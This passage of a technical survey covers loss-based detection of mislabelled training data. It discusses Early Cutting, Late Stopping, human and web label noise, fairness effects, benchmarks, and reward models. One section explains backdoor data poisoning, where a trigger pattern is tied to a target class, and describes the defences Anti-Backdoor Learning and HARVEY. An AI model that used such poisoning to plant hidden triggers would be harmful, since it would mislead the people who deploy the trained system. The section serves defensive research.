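Suppose the network gives the airplane over the sea a probability of 0.7 for "ship" in epoch 5. By epoch 40 it has learned to recognise wings and gives "airplane" 0.98 and "ship" 0.01. The loss on the given label, "ship", is then 4.6, and the network confidently predicts a different class. The method uses the gradient criterion because difficult clean pictures can also combine a high loss with high confidence. A small gradient means slight changes to the picture would hardly alter the loss, so the mismatch between the network's prediction and the label is stable.

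The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise when each method keeps 60% of the training examples. The last two columns describe the additional examples that Early Cutting removed.

| Noise | Small-loss selection | Earliest-learned examples | With Early Cutting | Extra examples removed | Share of these mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 83.0% | 89.4% | 89.7% | 98 | 56% |
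| To a similar class | 83.8% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 191 | 95% |
| Pair | 84.2% | 84.7% | 85.9% | 161 | 46% |
| Instance-dependent | 82.9% | 83.1% | 84.3% | 300 | 91% |

Under instance-dependent noise, removing 300 examples raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, although about 12% of the remaining labels were wrong. Under pair noise, accuracy rose by about as much, even though more than half of the extra examples removed were clean. Yuan and colleagues argue that losing a few clean examples does little harm here because many other early-learned examples show the same patterns. They don't report the spread over repeated runs for this comparison, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

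The complete method beat every alternative in the paper's tests. With 40% instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, it reached 69.9% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for the next best method and 51.6% for ordinary training. On the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, it reached 87.4%, compared with 86.3% for the next best method and 80.0% for ordinary training. But the method also trains two networks that learn from each other's predictions, so the cutting step may not account for the whole lead.

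### Mistakes that people make

A computer program generated the instance-dependent noise in those experiments. In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) tested whether networks also learn people's mistakes as patterns. They applied Feldman and Zhang's measure of memorisation to a set of CIFAR-10N labels with one worker's answer per image, about 17% of them wrong. They trained 1,500 networks, each without a random 30% of the examples under study, then repeated this with artificial noise in which the same classes were confused as often as in the workers' labels, but regardless of what the images looked like.

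They then looked for wrong labels that the networks predicted more than 60% of the time, whether or not the example was in the training data. There were visibly more of these among the human mistakes than among the artificial ones. The networks must have learned these mistakes from patterns in other examples. Many of the images formed tight clusters, such as deer labelled "horse" and airplanes labelled "ship" or "bird".

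Loss-based detection is likely to miss wrong labels that a model learns early, because their loss should be low early in training, in every repeated run and after every learning-rate restart.

Lim and colleagues also generated noise of this kind by relabelling whole clusters of similar images. At a noise rate of 35% on CIFAR-10, the methods they tested were 4.5 to 9.0 percentage points less accurate with this noise than with noise concentrated near the boundaries between classes.

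Wei and colleagues had already found that networks become highly confident in human mistakes more easily than in artificial ones. On the "worst" set of CIFAR-10N, ordinary training was 9.0 percentage points less accurate with the human labels than with artificial noise that had the same rates of confusion between classes. DivideMix was only 0.3 points less accurate with the human labels, and Liu and colleagues' early-learning method was 1.6 points more accurate. On CIFAR-100, most gaps were small. The difficulty of human mistakes therefore depends on the method and dataset.

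### Mistakes from web searches

Labels from web searches raise a different problem, because the picture may not belong to any class in the dataset. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, collected images by searching the web and had people check whether each label was correct. They then replaced between 0% and 80% of the images in two well-labelled datasets, Mini-ImageNet and Stanford Cars (196 classes of car), with wrongly labelled web images.

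With symmetric noise, test accuracy peaked during training and then fell, and the drop grew with the noise rate. With web noise, the drop was much smaller, and close to zero on Stanford Cars. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks "may not learn patterns first" on web noise and that early stopping may be less effective there.

However, a small drop in accuracy is only indirect evidence about the order of learning. It would also occur if a network fitted the clean examples first and then memorised the web mistakes without much harm. Web noise was less harmful than symmetric noise. Networks trained from scratch on Stanford Cars had a peak accuracy, averaged over the noise levels, of 77.7% with web noise and 53.8% with symmetric noise. Comparing the losses of clean and mislabelled examples during training would be a more direct test.

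There is still good reason to expect a weaker loss signal from web noise. If a picture of a dog is labelled "frog" and "dog" is not one of the classes, the network has no obvious alternative to "frog", so the loss may rise much less early in training.

Web noise was also harder to counteract. At 50% noise on Mini-ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues' own method raised peak accuracy by 16.3 percentage points under symmetric noise but by only 2.4 under web noise. Their finding that web noise does less damage than symmetric noise doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues, who compared human and artificial mistakes on the same images. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the images differed as well as the labels.

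### Correct labels that look wrong

If a dataset has 5,000 pictures of ordinary dogs and 50 of a rare hairless breed, the rare dogs' shared features affect the network's weights only about a hundredth as strongly as the ordinary dogs' do. The network may have to fit the rare pictures almost one by one, as it does with wrong labels. Other correctly labelled pictures are hard to learn because they are blurred or lie close to the boundary between two classes.

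Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, note that ambiguous clean examples and mislabelled ones can both have high EL2N scores, so a single threshold may discard both. They combine EL2N with the share of an example's nearest neighbours that have a different label and the example's distance from the centre of the nearest cluster of similar pictures. They tested this combination only with symmetric noise. The neighbour measure may be less helpful for a picture of an airplane over the sea if the network places it among correctly labelled ships.

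A detector of wrong labels can have high overall precision and still flag much of a small group of clean examples. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 pictures has 10,000 mislabelled pictures, 39,800 clean pictures of common kinds and 200 clean pictures of a rare kind. A detector flags 9,500 of the mislabelled pictures, 400 of the common clean ones and 100 of the rare clean ones. Its precision is 95%, and it flags only about 1% of the common clean pictures, but deleting everything it flagged would remove half of the rare clean ones.

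A model trained on the remaining data has fewer examples of that group to learn from, so its predictions get worse mainly for the people or cases in that group. Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet result suggests that overall accuracy can fall too.

Several experiments have found unequal effects of this kind:

- *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) trained models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using data with some flipped labels. Selecting low-loss examples as clean could make the resulting model unfair with respect to gender.
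- *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested DivideMix and two other methods for noisy labels on images in which a minority group made up 30% of the data. For the majority, the models' probabilities remained reliable when fewer than 25% of the labels were wrong. For the minority, they were sensitive to label errors even at low noise rates.
- *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a filter meant to protect the privacy of training data. On coloured digits, it removed more examples with the less common colour for their class, and accuracy on those groups fell more. The filter doesn't look for wrong labels, but it targets examples that a network is prone to memorise, as many noise scores do.

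Mislabelled examples can also be mistaken for minority-group examples, because both can have a high loss. Some methods try to help minority groups by collecting the examples that a first model gets wrong and using them to retrain the final classifier. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) found that, as label noise increased, mislabelled majority examples made up more of that collection and drowned out the real minority examples.

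### Late Stopping

Early stopping and small-loss selection give a network little chance to learn difficult clean examples. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) argue in *Late Stopping* that this can become self-reinforcing. If a network trains only on examples that already have low loss, it gets better at common patterns, and the selection continues to exclude rare ones.

Their method starts with the whole noisy dataset and removes a small part at a time:

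1. Train a network well beyond the point where its test accuracy begins to fall.
2. For each example, record the first epoch in which the network has predicted the given label k times in a row.
3. Stop when a preset share of the examples, for instance 95%, has reached this point, and remove the rest.
4. Train a new network from new random weights on the remaining examples, and repeat until the total removed matches the noise rate.

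Each round removes only the labels that the network is slowest to learn. The next network trains on data with fewer wrong labels, so it is more likely to learn difficult clean examples before it memorises the remaining wrong labels.

The table compares this learning time with the loss as a noise score. It gives the percentage of mislabelled examples among the 5,000 that each score ranks as most suspicious, out of 45,000. With 40% label noise, flagging examples at random would give about 40%.

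| Dataset and noise | Highest loss | Latest learned |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 77.3% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 84.7% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 42.6% | 91.8% |

Under instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, the loss was hardly better than chance. The comparison may be unfair to the loss, because both scores came from the same long training, during which networks memorise many wrong labels. Averaging the loss over the early epochs might have worked better.

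Late Stopping kept about 24,000 of the roughly 27,000 clean examples in that dataset. Me-Momentum, another method designed to retain difficult clean examples, kept about 20,800. Test accuracy was 59.3% for Late Stopping, 58.4% for Me-Momentum and 43.7% for ordinary training. However, the extra rounds take time. On CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, Late Stopping took 9.5 hours and Co-teaching took 3.3.

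Yuan and colleagues also found that their method still removed some clean pictures of rare kinds and kept wrong labels on pictures that resembled a common type of the wrong class. When they ranked the examples by loss, with the most suspicious last, these wrongly kept examples had an average position of about 23,700 out of 45,000. With correct labels, the same examples averaged about 29,500, so the correct labels looked more suspicious than the wrong ones.

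Early Cutting came two years after Late Stopping and builds on it. It tries to remove some of the wrong labels that the network learns early. Its developers warn that, with severe noise or very uneven class sizes, it could mistake clean examples from small classes for these wrong labels.

### Using high-loss examples less often

A method can also reduce the influence of suspect examples without removing them permanently. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels*, alternate between two modes of training. One version multiplies the gradient of an example with loss L by

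weight = (1 + L) / (1 + L + L²/2)

This gives a weight of 0.995 at a loss of 0.1, 0.80 at a loss of 1 and 0.47 at a loss of 3. In the stricter mode, the weight is zero above a threshold. If the threshold is 2, the example with a loss of 3 has no influence until the method switches back and its weight returns to 0.47. The model therefore gets repeated chances to learn a rare clean picture, but also to learn a wrong label, which is why the method keeps the weights of high-loss examples low and includes them only at intervals.

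### Backdoors: when a low loss is suspicious

Mislabelled examples can also be part of a backdoor attack. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some training pictures and usually labels them all as one target class. The trained network works normally on ordinary pictures but predicts the target class whenever the trigger appears.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 under each of nine kinds of backdoor attack, with 10% of the training data poisoned each time. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs.

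A trigger is a strong signal that many examples share, so networks learn it quickly, as they do the common patterns in clean data. Small-loss selection would therefore tend to treat poisoned examples as especially clean. If 10% of the data is poisoned, and the method drops the 20% of examples with the highest loss and all of those are clean, the poisoned share rises to 12.5%.

Li and colleagues argue that deleting the examples with the lowest loss is not a sufficient defence. Some poisoned examples still have a high loss, and a few can be enough to create a backdoor. After about 20 epochs, many clean examples also have a low loss. Their defence therefore first increases the difference in loss between clean and poisoned examples. Early in training, it lowers the loss on an example as usual while that loss is above 0.5, but raises it once it falls below 0.5. This holds most clean examples near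 0.5, while the poisoned ones tend to fall below it because the network learns them so fast.

The defence then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the rest of training, it raises the loss on these examples and lowers it on all the others. Pumpout also used gradient ascent, but on the examples with the highest loss. A small isolated set can be enough because the poisoned examples share a trigger, so weakening the trigger's link to the target class in some of them affects the others too. In one test, isolating 1% of the data was enough even when half of it was poisoned.

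*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists three later defences that refine this approach. Another, HARVEY, comes from Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. They object to a fixed loss threshold because some clean examples have losses as low as those of poisoned ones. HARVEY trains a network to become as sensitive to the backdoor as possible, and uses it to find the poisoned examples:

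1. Train a network on all the data and select the half with the lowest loss, which contains most of the poisoned examples.
2. Train a second network on that half, while raising its loss on the other half.
3. Use the second network's losses to divide the data again, and repeat, so that the selected part contains a growing share of poisoned examples.
4. Return clean examples that ended up in the suspect set, discard the rest of that set, and train a new network on the remaining data.

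With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, this defence reduced the average success rate of six attacks from nearly 100% to below 1%. Test accuracy was 93.6%, almost the same as without a defence. Anti-Backdoor Learning left an average success rate of about 11% and reduced accuracy by about five percentage points. HARVEY found 99.7% of the poisoned examples. About a third of the examples it removed were clean, but as with Early Cutting, losing some easy clean examples did little harm to overall accuracy.

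How quickly a network learns poisoned examples may depend on the attack and the stage of training. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) notes that Li and colleagues observed the difference in learning speed between poisoned and clean examples mainly in early training, and did not analyse attack types separately. A low loss alone is weak evidence of an attack, because most easy clean examples also have a low loss.

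### Reviewing flagged examples

Defenders of loss-based selection can reply that people can use a noise score to choose which examples to check first, rather than which to delete. In the invented dataset with the rare group, reviewers who made no mistakes would correct the 9,500 wrong labels among the 10,000 flagged pictures and keep the other 500, including all 100 rare ones. A false alarm would then take a few seconds of a reviewer's time instead of removing a useful training example.

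Manual review takes the least work when the list is short and most of the examples on it are mislabelled. Under instance-dependent noise, about 274 of the 300 extra examples that Early Cutting removed from CIFAR-10 were mislabelled. Under pair noise, more than half of the 161 removed examples were clean, so there is a stronger reason to check them before deleting any.

If there are too many flagged examples to check, a network can still train on the pictures without their labels. Yuan and colleagues did this with the examples their full selection procedure removed, using a method that guesses the missing labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise rose from 69.9% to 75.4%. This may help rare groups less, because a network that has seen few correctly labelled examples of a group is likely to guess the group's other labels badly.

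A reviewer who works down from the highest average losses may never see an airplane labelled "ship" if the network learned that label early, because its average loss is low. Checking a random sample would show roughly how common such mistakes are. A second list of examples whose labels differ from the network's predictions late in training, as in Early Cutting, could find some of them.

Reviewers also make mistakes, especially on pictures that misled the original labellers. In CIFAR-10N, all three workers gave the same label for only 60% of the images, and a majority vote still left 9% of the labels wrong. Larger images or expert reviewers should reduce these errors, but some pictures have more than one correct label. Wei and colleagues found CIFAR-100 photographs of a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man", so reviewers would need a rule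 for which label to keep.

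## 2025–2026: Comparing detectors on equal terms, and trying them beyond image classification

Most researchers tested their own detection methods with their own networks, noise and training schedules, so the figures reported so far are hard to compare. Pickler and colleagues computed 25 noise scores under the same conditions on 17 combinations of dataset and label noise, ten with images and seven with tables of numbers such as sensor readings.

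### Three choices behind a noise score

The benchmark describes most scores by three choices:

1. Whether the network trained on the example. An in-sample score comes from a network trained on the whole dataset. For an out-of-sample score, one splits the data into several parts and trains one network per part, each time leaving that part out. Each network then scores only the examples it has never seen.
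2. How to measure disagreement with the label. The options include the cross-entropy loss, the logit margin, and simply whether the network predicts a different class.
3. How to combine the readings. One can use only the last epoch, average the disagreement over all epochs, or average the probabilities over all epochs and compute the disagreement once at the end.

Co-teaching's selection rule, for example, uses an in-sample loss from the latest epoch, while AUM uses an in-sample margin averaged over epochs. Pickler and colleagues also tested eight combinations that they had not found in earlier work. One of them, the logit margin of the averaged probabilities, turned out to be the most reliable score overall:

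score = log(highest average probability of any other class / average probability of the assigned class)

The next table uses invented probabilities to compare a mislabelled picture with a difficult but correctly labelled one. The "rival" is the other class with the highest average probability.

| Epoch | Mislabelled: given label | Mislabelled: rival | Difficult clean: given label | Difficult clean: rival |
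|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The mean loss is 1.24 for the mislabelled picture and 1.38 for the clean one, so ranking by mean loss puts them in the wrong order. The average probability of the given label is nearly the same for both. The new score is log(0.55/0.40), or +0.32, for the mislabelled picture and log(0.20/0.42), or −0.74, for the clean one. The scores differ because only the mislabelled picture has a single strong rival label.

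The metric is the false negative rate when each detector flags as many examples as there are wrong labels.

### Mean loss is not always better than the last loss

The table gives the percentage of wrong labels missed on the image datasets, using in-sample scores.

| Dataset and noise | Last-epoch loss | Mean loss | Margin of averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 20% | 9.0 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
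| CIFAR-10, pair, 20% | 13.3 | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 20% | 12.6 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, pair, 20% | 49.3 | 47.1 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate labels, 9% | 33.9 | 26.3 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels, 40% | 15.8 | 17.2 | 12.6 |
| Clothing1M, 38% | 32.3 | 32.1 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N, 19% | 43.8 | 36.2 | 35.1 |

Averaging the loss helped under symmetric noise but hurt under pair noise on CIFAR-10 and on the worst human labels of CIFAR-10N. Averaging doesn't always hurt when the mistakes are human, since it helped on CIFAR-10N's aggregate labels and on Food-101N.

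The choice of disagreement measure often mattered more than averaging. Under pair noise on CIFAR-100, both loss scores missed almost half of the wrong labels. Averaging the probabilities instead of the losses reduced the share missed only from 47.1% to 41.4%. Averaging the margin instead of the loss reduced it to 22.2%, and doing both reduced it to 17.7%. This fits the earlier explanation that, under pair noise, many difficult clean pictures have at least as high a loss as a mislabelled one.

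A much cruder score did about as well under pair noise. It counts the epochs in which the network predicted a class other than the given label, and it missed 5.6% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and 17.7% on CIFAR-100. It ranks examples in the same way as Swayamdipta and colleagues' "correctness".

The learning time used in Late Stopping did much worse, missing 22.0% under pair noise on CIFAR-10. Pickler and colleagues recorded the first epoch in which the network predicted the given label, so one lucky prediction could make a wrong label look clean. Learning time had looked much better in the original Late Stopping experiments, which trained for longer and removed examples over several rounds.

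No score was best in every test. On Food-101N, for example, the average probability of the given label missed 33.1%, two percentage points less than the margin of the averaged probabilities did.

On Clothing1M, even the best detector missed more than a quarter of the wrong labels. If experts corrected everything it flagged, the noise rate would fall from 38% to about 11%. One of the 14 classes had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most detectors did no better than chance on it. When wrong labels outnumber correct ones this heavily, they are unlikely to stand out as exceptions during training.

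### Choosing which epochs to average

Pickler and colleagues chose the length of each training run by accuracy on a noisy validation set. Most of the image networks therefore stopped before they had memorised many wrong labels, which favours the last-epoch loss. The last-epoch loss did worse on some of the tabular datasets, where the networks memorised more. On a dataset of human activities with 20% symmetric noise, it missed 33.9% of the wrong labels, while the mean loss missed 5.5%.

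To see whether a better choice of epochs would help, the group trained networks for twice as long and saved the outputs from every epoch. They then tried up to 1,250 ranges of epochs and picked the best one using a small set of examples known to be clean or mislabelled. When this set was 1% of the training data, or about 500 CIFAR-10 images, the share missed by mean loss fell from 15.9% to 7.8% under pair noise and from 17.1% to 12.9% on the worst labels of CIFAR-10N. Checking 10% of the data brought little further improvement.

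Under pair noise on CIFAR-10, the best epoch ranges for averaging the loss began around epoch 50, when the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its initial value. This is almost the opposite of the advice for AUM, which is to stop measuring at the first drop. Early in training, a network that can't yet distinguish similar classes may give many clean images a high loss. After the rate drops, it may distinguish these classes well for some epochs before it memorises the wrong labels.

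Tuning helped less with the margin of the averaged probabilities, which already missed only 6.1% under pair noise without any checked labels. On CIFAR-100, mean loss still missed 41.6% after its range of epochs was tuned on 1% of the data, so tuning could not compensate for an unsuitable measure.

Tuning on very few examples can also make detection worse. One fraud-detection dataset in the benchmark has about 1,100 training examples, so 1% is about 11 examples, of which perhaps two are mislabelled. Choosing the epochs using so few examples raised the share of mislabelled examples that mean loss missed from 10.8% to 22.7%, with large differences between runs.

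### Held-out predictions did not reliably help

In the benchmark, out-of-sample scores were usually worse than in-sample scores, even though they avoid memorisation. With the mean margin, switching to out-of-sample scores raised the share of wrong labels missed under pair noise from 8.3% to 18.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.2% to 35.5% on CIFAR-100. Under symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the share rose from 7.1% to 7.9%.

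Held-out predictions helped some single-epoch scores. On the aggregate labels of CIFAR-10N, the last-epoch margin missed 29.9% with them and 33.4% without. They also helped on some tabular datasets where the networks had memorised the labels. But averaging over epochs solved the same problem better and needed only one training run.

Pickler and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results but didn't test either. Each network trains on less data, so it may be a worse classifier. The networks may also differ in how confident they are, in which case their scores aren't directly comparable.

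Confident learning, a widely used family of methods that normally relies on held-out predictions, did worse than the simple last-epoch margin in nearly all the tests. It sets a separate threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on examples carrying its label. If a picture labelled "cat" has a probability of "dog" above the threshold for "dog", the method counts it as a probable dog.

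These methods determine how many examples to flag, so comparing them at a fixed number could put them at a disadvantage. The group therefore repeated the comparison using each method's own number of flags. Under pair noise on CIFAR-10, one version of confident learning then missed 15.6% of the wrong labels, while the margin of the averaged probabilities missed 3.3% with the same number of flags.

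### The O2U-Net entry has no restarts

The benchmark's version of O2U-Net uses mean loss without a cyclical learning rate, so its results are not evidence against restarts. Pickler and colleagues themselves call cyclical rates a promising way to improve detection.

In the tuning results, including the early epochs made mean loss a worse detector under pair noise, so some of O2U-Net's advantage could come from leaving them out. A test of restarts could also control for this by averaging loss over an equally late stretch of an ordinary run without restarts.

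### Labels that are positions

Loss curves can also reveal mistakes in labels that aren't classes. In pose estimation, a label gives the position of a joint in an image, and annotators can place it wrongly. Cardinale, Proietti and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot in 2D Infants' Pose Estimation*, studied this problem in videos of 46 premature babies, whose movements doctors check for early signs of neurological problems. The researchers shifted between 3% and 21% of the joint positions at random and trained three kinds of network with squared error as the loss.

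Their method, REMIND, describes each joint's loss curve by two numbers:

relative drop = (highest loss − lowest loss) / (highest loss + lowest loss)

timing = (epoch of lowest loss − epoch of highest loss) / number of epochs

For a correctly placed joint, the loss usually falls a long way and reaches its lowest point late in training. If it falls from 2.0 in epoch 1 to a low of 0.1 in epoch 200 of a 210-epoch run, the relative drop is 0.90 and the timing is 0.95. Both values tend to be lower for a misplaced joint. A clustering algorithm then divides the joints into two groups, without requiring the number of misplaced joints as input.

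REMIND reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for small-loss selection using the loss at a single moment. The comparison didn't include mean loss, so it is unclear how much the shape of the loss curve adds beyond its average.

Even so, many of the flagged joints were correctly placed. With 3% of the joints misplaced, one network found 90% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged only 4% of the correct joints. In 1,000 joints, it would flag about 27 misplaced ones and 40 correct ones, for a precision of 41%. Leaving out the flagged joints still improved training considerably. In the hardest test, one network's average precision, a standard accuracy measure for this task, fell from 0.733 with clean labels to 0.397 with noisy ones and recovered to 0.715 after filtering.

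Some correctly marked joints have a high loss because a blanket or a hand hides them. To distinguish these from misplaced joints, Cardinale, Moccia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation*, turned the task into classification. Their network takes an image and a marked position, and predicts which joint is there and whether it is on the left or right side of the body. They recorded the cross-entropy loss for each of the two predictions. If somebody has marked a patch of blanket as an elbow, the label doesn't match the image at that position.

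The two losses detect different mistakes. With randomly shifted joints, the timing of the joint-type loss alone gave an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of mistakes found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the researchers swapped left and right labels instead, the same measure had an F1 of 0.001, because a left elbow labelled "right elbow" is still an elbow. The left–right loss did detect the swaps. With all the measures combined, F1 was 0.89 when 10% of the labels were swapped and 0.70 when 40% were. Swapping works like pair noise with two classes, so at 50% the labels would contain no information about which side is which.

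Cross-entropy did better than squared error at every noise level, although the networks also differed. The group then tested the method on COCO, a much more varied collection of photographs, using 14,000 images with randomly shifted joint labels. The table also shows the F1 score from flagging every joint and the average precision of a pose network trained with and without the flagged joints.

| Joints misplaced | F1 of the detector | F1 if every joint is flagged | Average precision, all joints | Average precision, filtered |
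|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.633 | 0.601 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.544 | 0.618 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.542 | 0.599 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.522 | 0.573 |

At 10% noise, filtering did more harm than good. The clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so it discards too many correct joints when mistakes are rare. The detector's F1 rises with the noise rate, but so does the F1 from flagging everything. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the losses separate correct from mislabelled joints better.

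### Text and fine-tuned language models

*Learning with Silver Standard Data for Zero-shot Relation Extraction* (Wang, Wang and Zeng, 2022) reports an early test on text. Each sentence mentioned two things, such as a person and a city, and the task was to name the relation between them. An existing language model labelled the training sentences. About a sixth of its labels were wrong on one dataset, TACRED, and more than half were wrong on another, Wiki80.

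The researchers used three methods to select a small set of probably clean sentences, then trained the labelling model further on that set. One method followed O2U-Net and selected the sentences with the lowest total loss. Another used negative learning, which picks a relation at random from all except the given one and trains a network to predict that the sentence does not express it. With 80 relations, that prediction is nearly always true, even if the given label is wrong. The table shows the F1 score on test sentences.

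| Training data for the labelling model | TACRED | Wiki80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 41.2 |
| All sentences | 54.7 | 44.6 |
| Selected by O2U-Net | 58.7 | 46.4 |
| Selected by DivideMix | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| Selected by negative learning | 62.1 | 49.9 |

Selecting sentences by loss worked better than using all of them, but negative learning worked better still. The O2U-Net version pre-trained at a constant learning rate, then ran a single five-epoch cycle in which the rate fell from that same value. Because the rate never rose, this version didn't test restarts, despite its name.

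*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) introduces Delora, a method for detecting mislabelled examples when fine-tuning language models. Delora attaches two low-rank add-ons to the model, one "clean" and one "noisy". During training, the penalty on changing the clean add-on grows while the penalty on changing the noisy one shrinks. The clean add-on therefore learns mainly in the early epochs, when the model should be fitting clean examples, and the noisy one learns mainly later. Delora treats an example as clean if its loss is lower with the clean add-on than with the noisy one, so nobody has to choose a loss threshold.

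On TREC, a collection of questions sorted by topic, Delora had a precision of 99.5% with 20% symmetric noise and 99.3% with 40%, compared with 81.2% and 60.2% for small-loss selection. The small-loss figures are very close to the shares of clean examples in the data, 80% and 60%. If precision here means the share of examples kept as clean that really are clean, small-loss selection did hardly better than picking examples at random. A stronger version, such as one that averages the loss over early epochs, might then have narrowed the gap.

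Delora also used GPT-4o, a commercial language model. It learned to recognise clean examples partly from cases where GPT-4o agreed with the given label. GPT-4o alone had a precision of only about 70%, so it can't explain the whole result, but the comparison doesn't show how well the two add-ons would work without GPT-4o.

### Pretrained models and few passes through the data

Large models usually start from pretrained weights and are then trained on each new example only a few times. They still tend to fit clean examples first, at least under symmetric noise. In *LiNC*, Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026) took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned only its last block and output layer to classify medical images.

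Their method gives each example a trust value, which starts at 1 and changes during training according to

change in trust ∝ entropy of the prediction − loss on the given label

Entropy is the average loss the network would have if its own probabilities were right. For the earlier prediction of 0.90 for "dog", 0.09 for "cat" and 0.01 for "fish", the entropy is 0.36. The label "dog" gives a loss of 0.105, which is below the entropy, so trust rises or stays high, while the label "fish" gives a loss of 4.605, which is above it, so trust falls. An uncertain prediction has high entropy, so a fairly high loss on a difficult picture lowers its trust value less.

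After five epochs, the trust values of clean and mislabelled examples were already far apart. On one set of organ scans with 20% symmetric noise, trust values had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for AUM and 0.60 for the number of forgetting events.

The network memorised the wrong labels if training continued. The table gives the test accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning at its best epoch and after all 70 epochs.

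| Images | Noise rate | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 20% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Tissue samples | 50% | 94.9% | 50.6% |
| Blood cells | 20% | 98.3% | 93.2% |
| Blood cells | 50% | 96.7% | 70.9% |
| Skin lesions | 20% | 81.5% | 79.2% |
| Skin lesions | 50% | 75.3% | 56.5% |

Pretraining and frozen layers therefore didn't prevent memorisation. A low-rank add-on should limit it, but only when there is enough data. According to *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, a rank-r add-on to a d × k weight matrix can't memorise every possible labelling once the number of examples exceeds the order of r(d + k − r). For d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, this is about 65,000, so a dataset of a few thousand examples could be far too small for the result to apply.

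Memorisation is hardly a problem for detection when training makes a single pass through the data. Training normally computes the loss on an example just before updating the weights with it, so the model has not yet trained on that label. But each example gets only one loss reading, and examples early in the pass may have high losses just because the model was less trained when it reached them. Comparing each loss with the average for its mini-batch would correct some of this, as would repeating the run with the examples in a different order.

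### Human preferences and checkable answers

Developers of language models often train a reward model on pairs of answers, with a label that says which answer a person preferred. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the usual loss is

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of preferred answer − reward of other answer))))

This is the two-class model's loss applied to the difference between two rewards, and a wrong label swaps the two answers. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) therefore treats the problem as two-class classification with noisy labels.

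Preference labels can be very noisy. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language model relabelled pairs that people had already judged, and its choice matched the human one only 68% of the time. If the other 32% were random mistakes, the two-class model would settle at a loss of 0.39 for clean pairs and 1.14 for mislabelled ones, a gap about half as large as at 20% noise. Some of the 32% are probably not mistakes, because people also disagree about which of two good answers is better. A high loss can then reflect unusual taste instead of a mistake, and averaging over reward models trained from different seeds wouldn't change that.

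Reward models can nevertheless learn from such data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained language model, for five epochs on preference labels, half of them random. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 75.7%, compared with 84.3% without added noise. With entirely random labels it was 53.2%, close to guessing. The model must have learned the shared pattern in the remaining labels, but final accuracy doesn't show whether it fitted the clean pairs first or had lower losses on them.

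*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) comes closer to testing selection. It flips labels in three preference datasets and compares several methods, including some that select examples. But it compares them by how accurately the trained model predicts rewards, which is only indirect evidence of how many flipped labels they find.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards differs more from ordinary classification. In the mathematics training that Chakma and colleagues studied, a program compares the model's answers with a reference answer, which could be wrong. Because the model doesn't train on the reference answer directly, it has to happen to produce a wrong one before it can be rewarded for it. It should therefore memorise such mistakes less easily than wrong labels in supervised training.

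A problem with a wrong reference answer would then look like a very hard problem with a correct one, because the model would almost never match the reference in either case. A comparison like the logit margin could help tell them apart. If 25 of 32 attempts give the same answer and it differs from the reference, the reference is worth checking. If all 32 answers are different, the problem is probably too hard for the model. This method would wrongly flag a correct reference when the model makes the same mistake every time.
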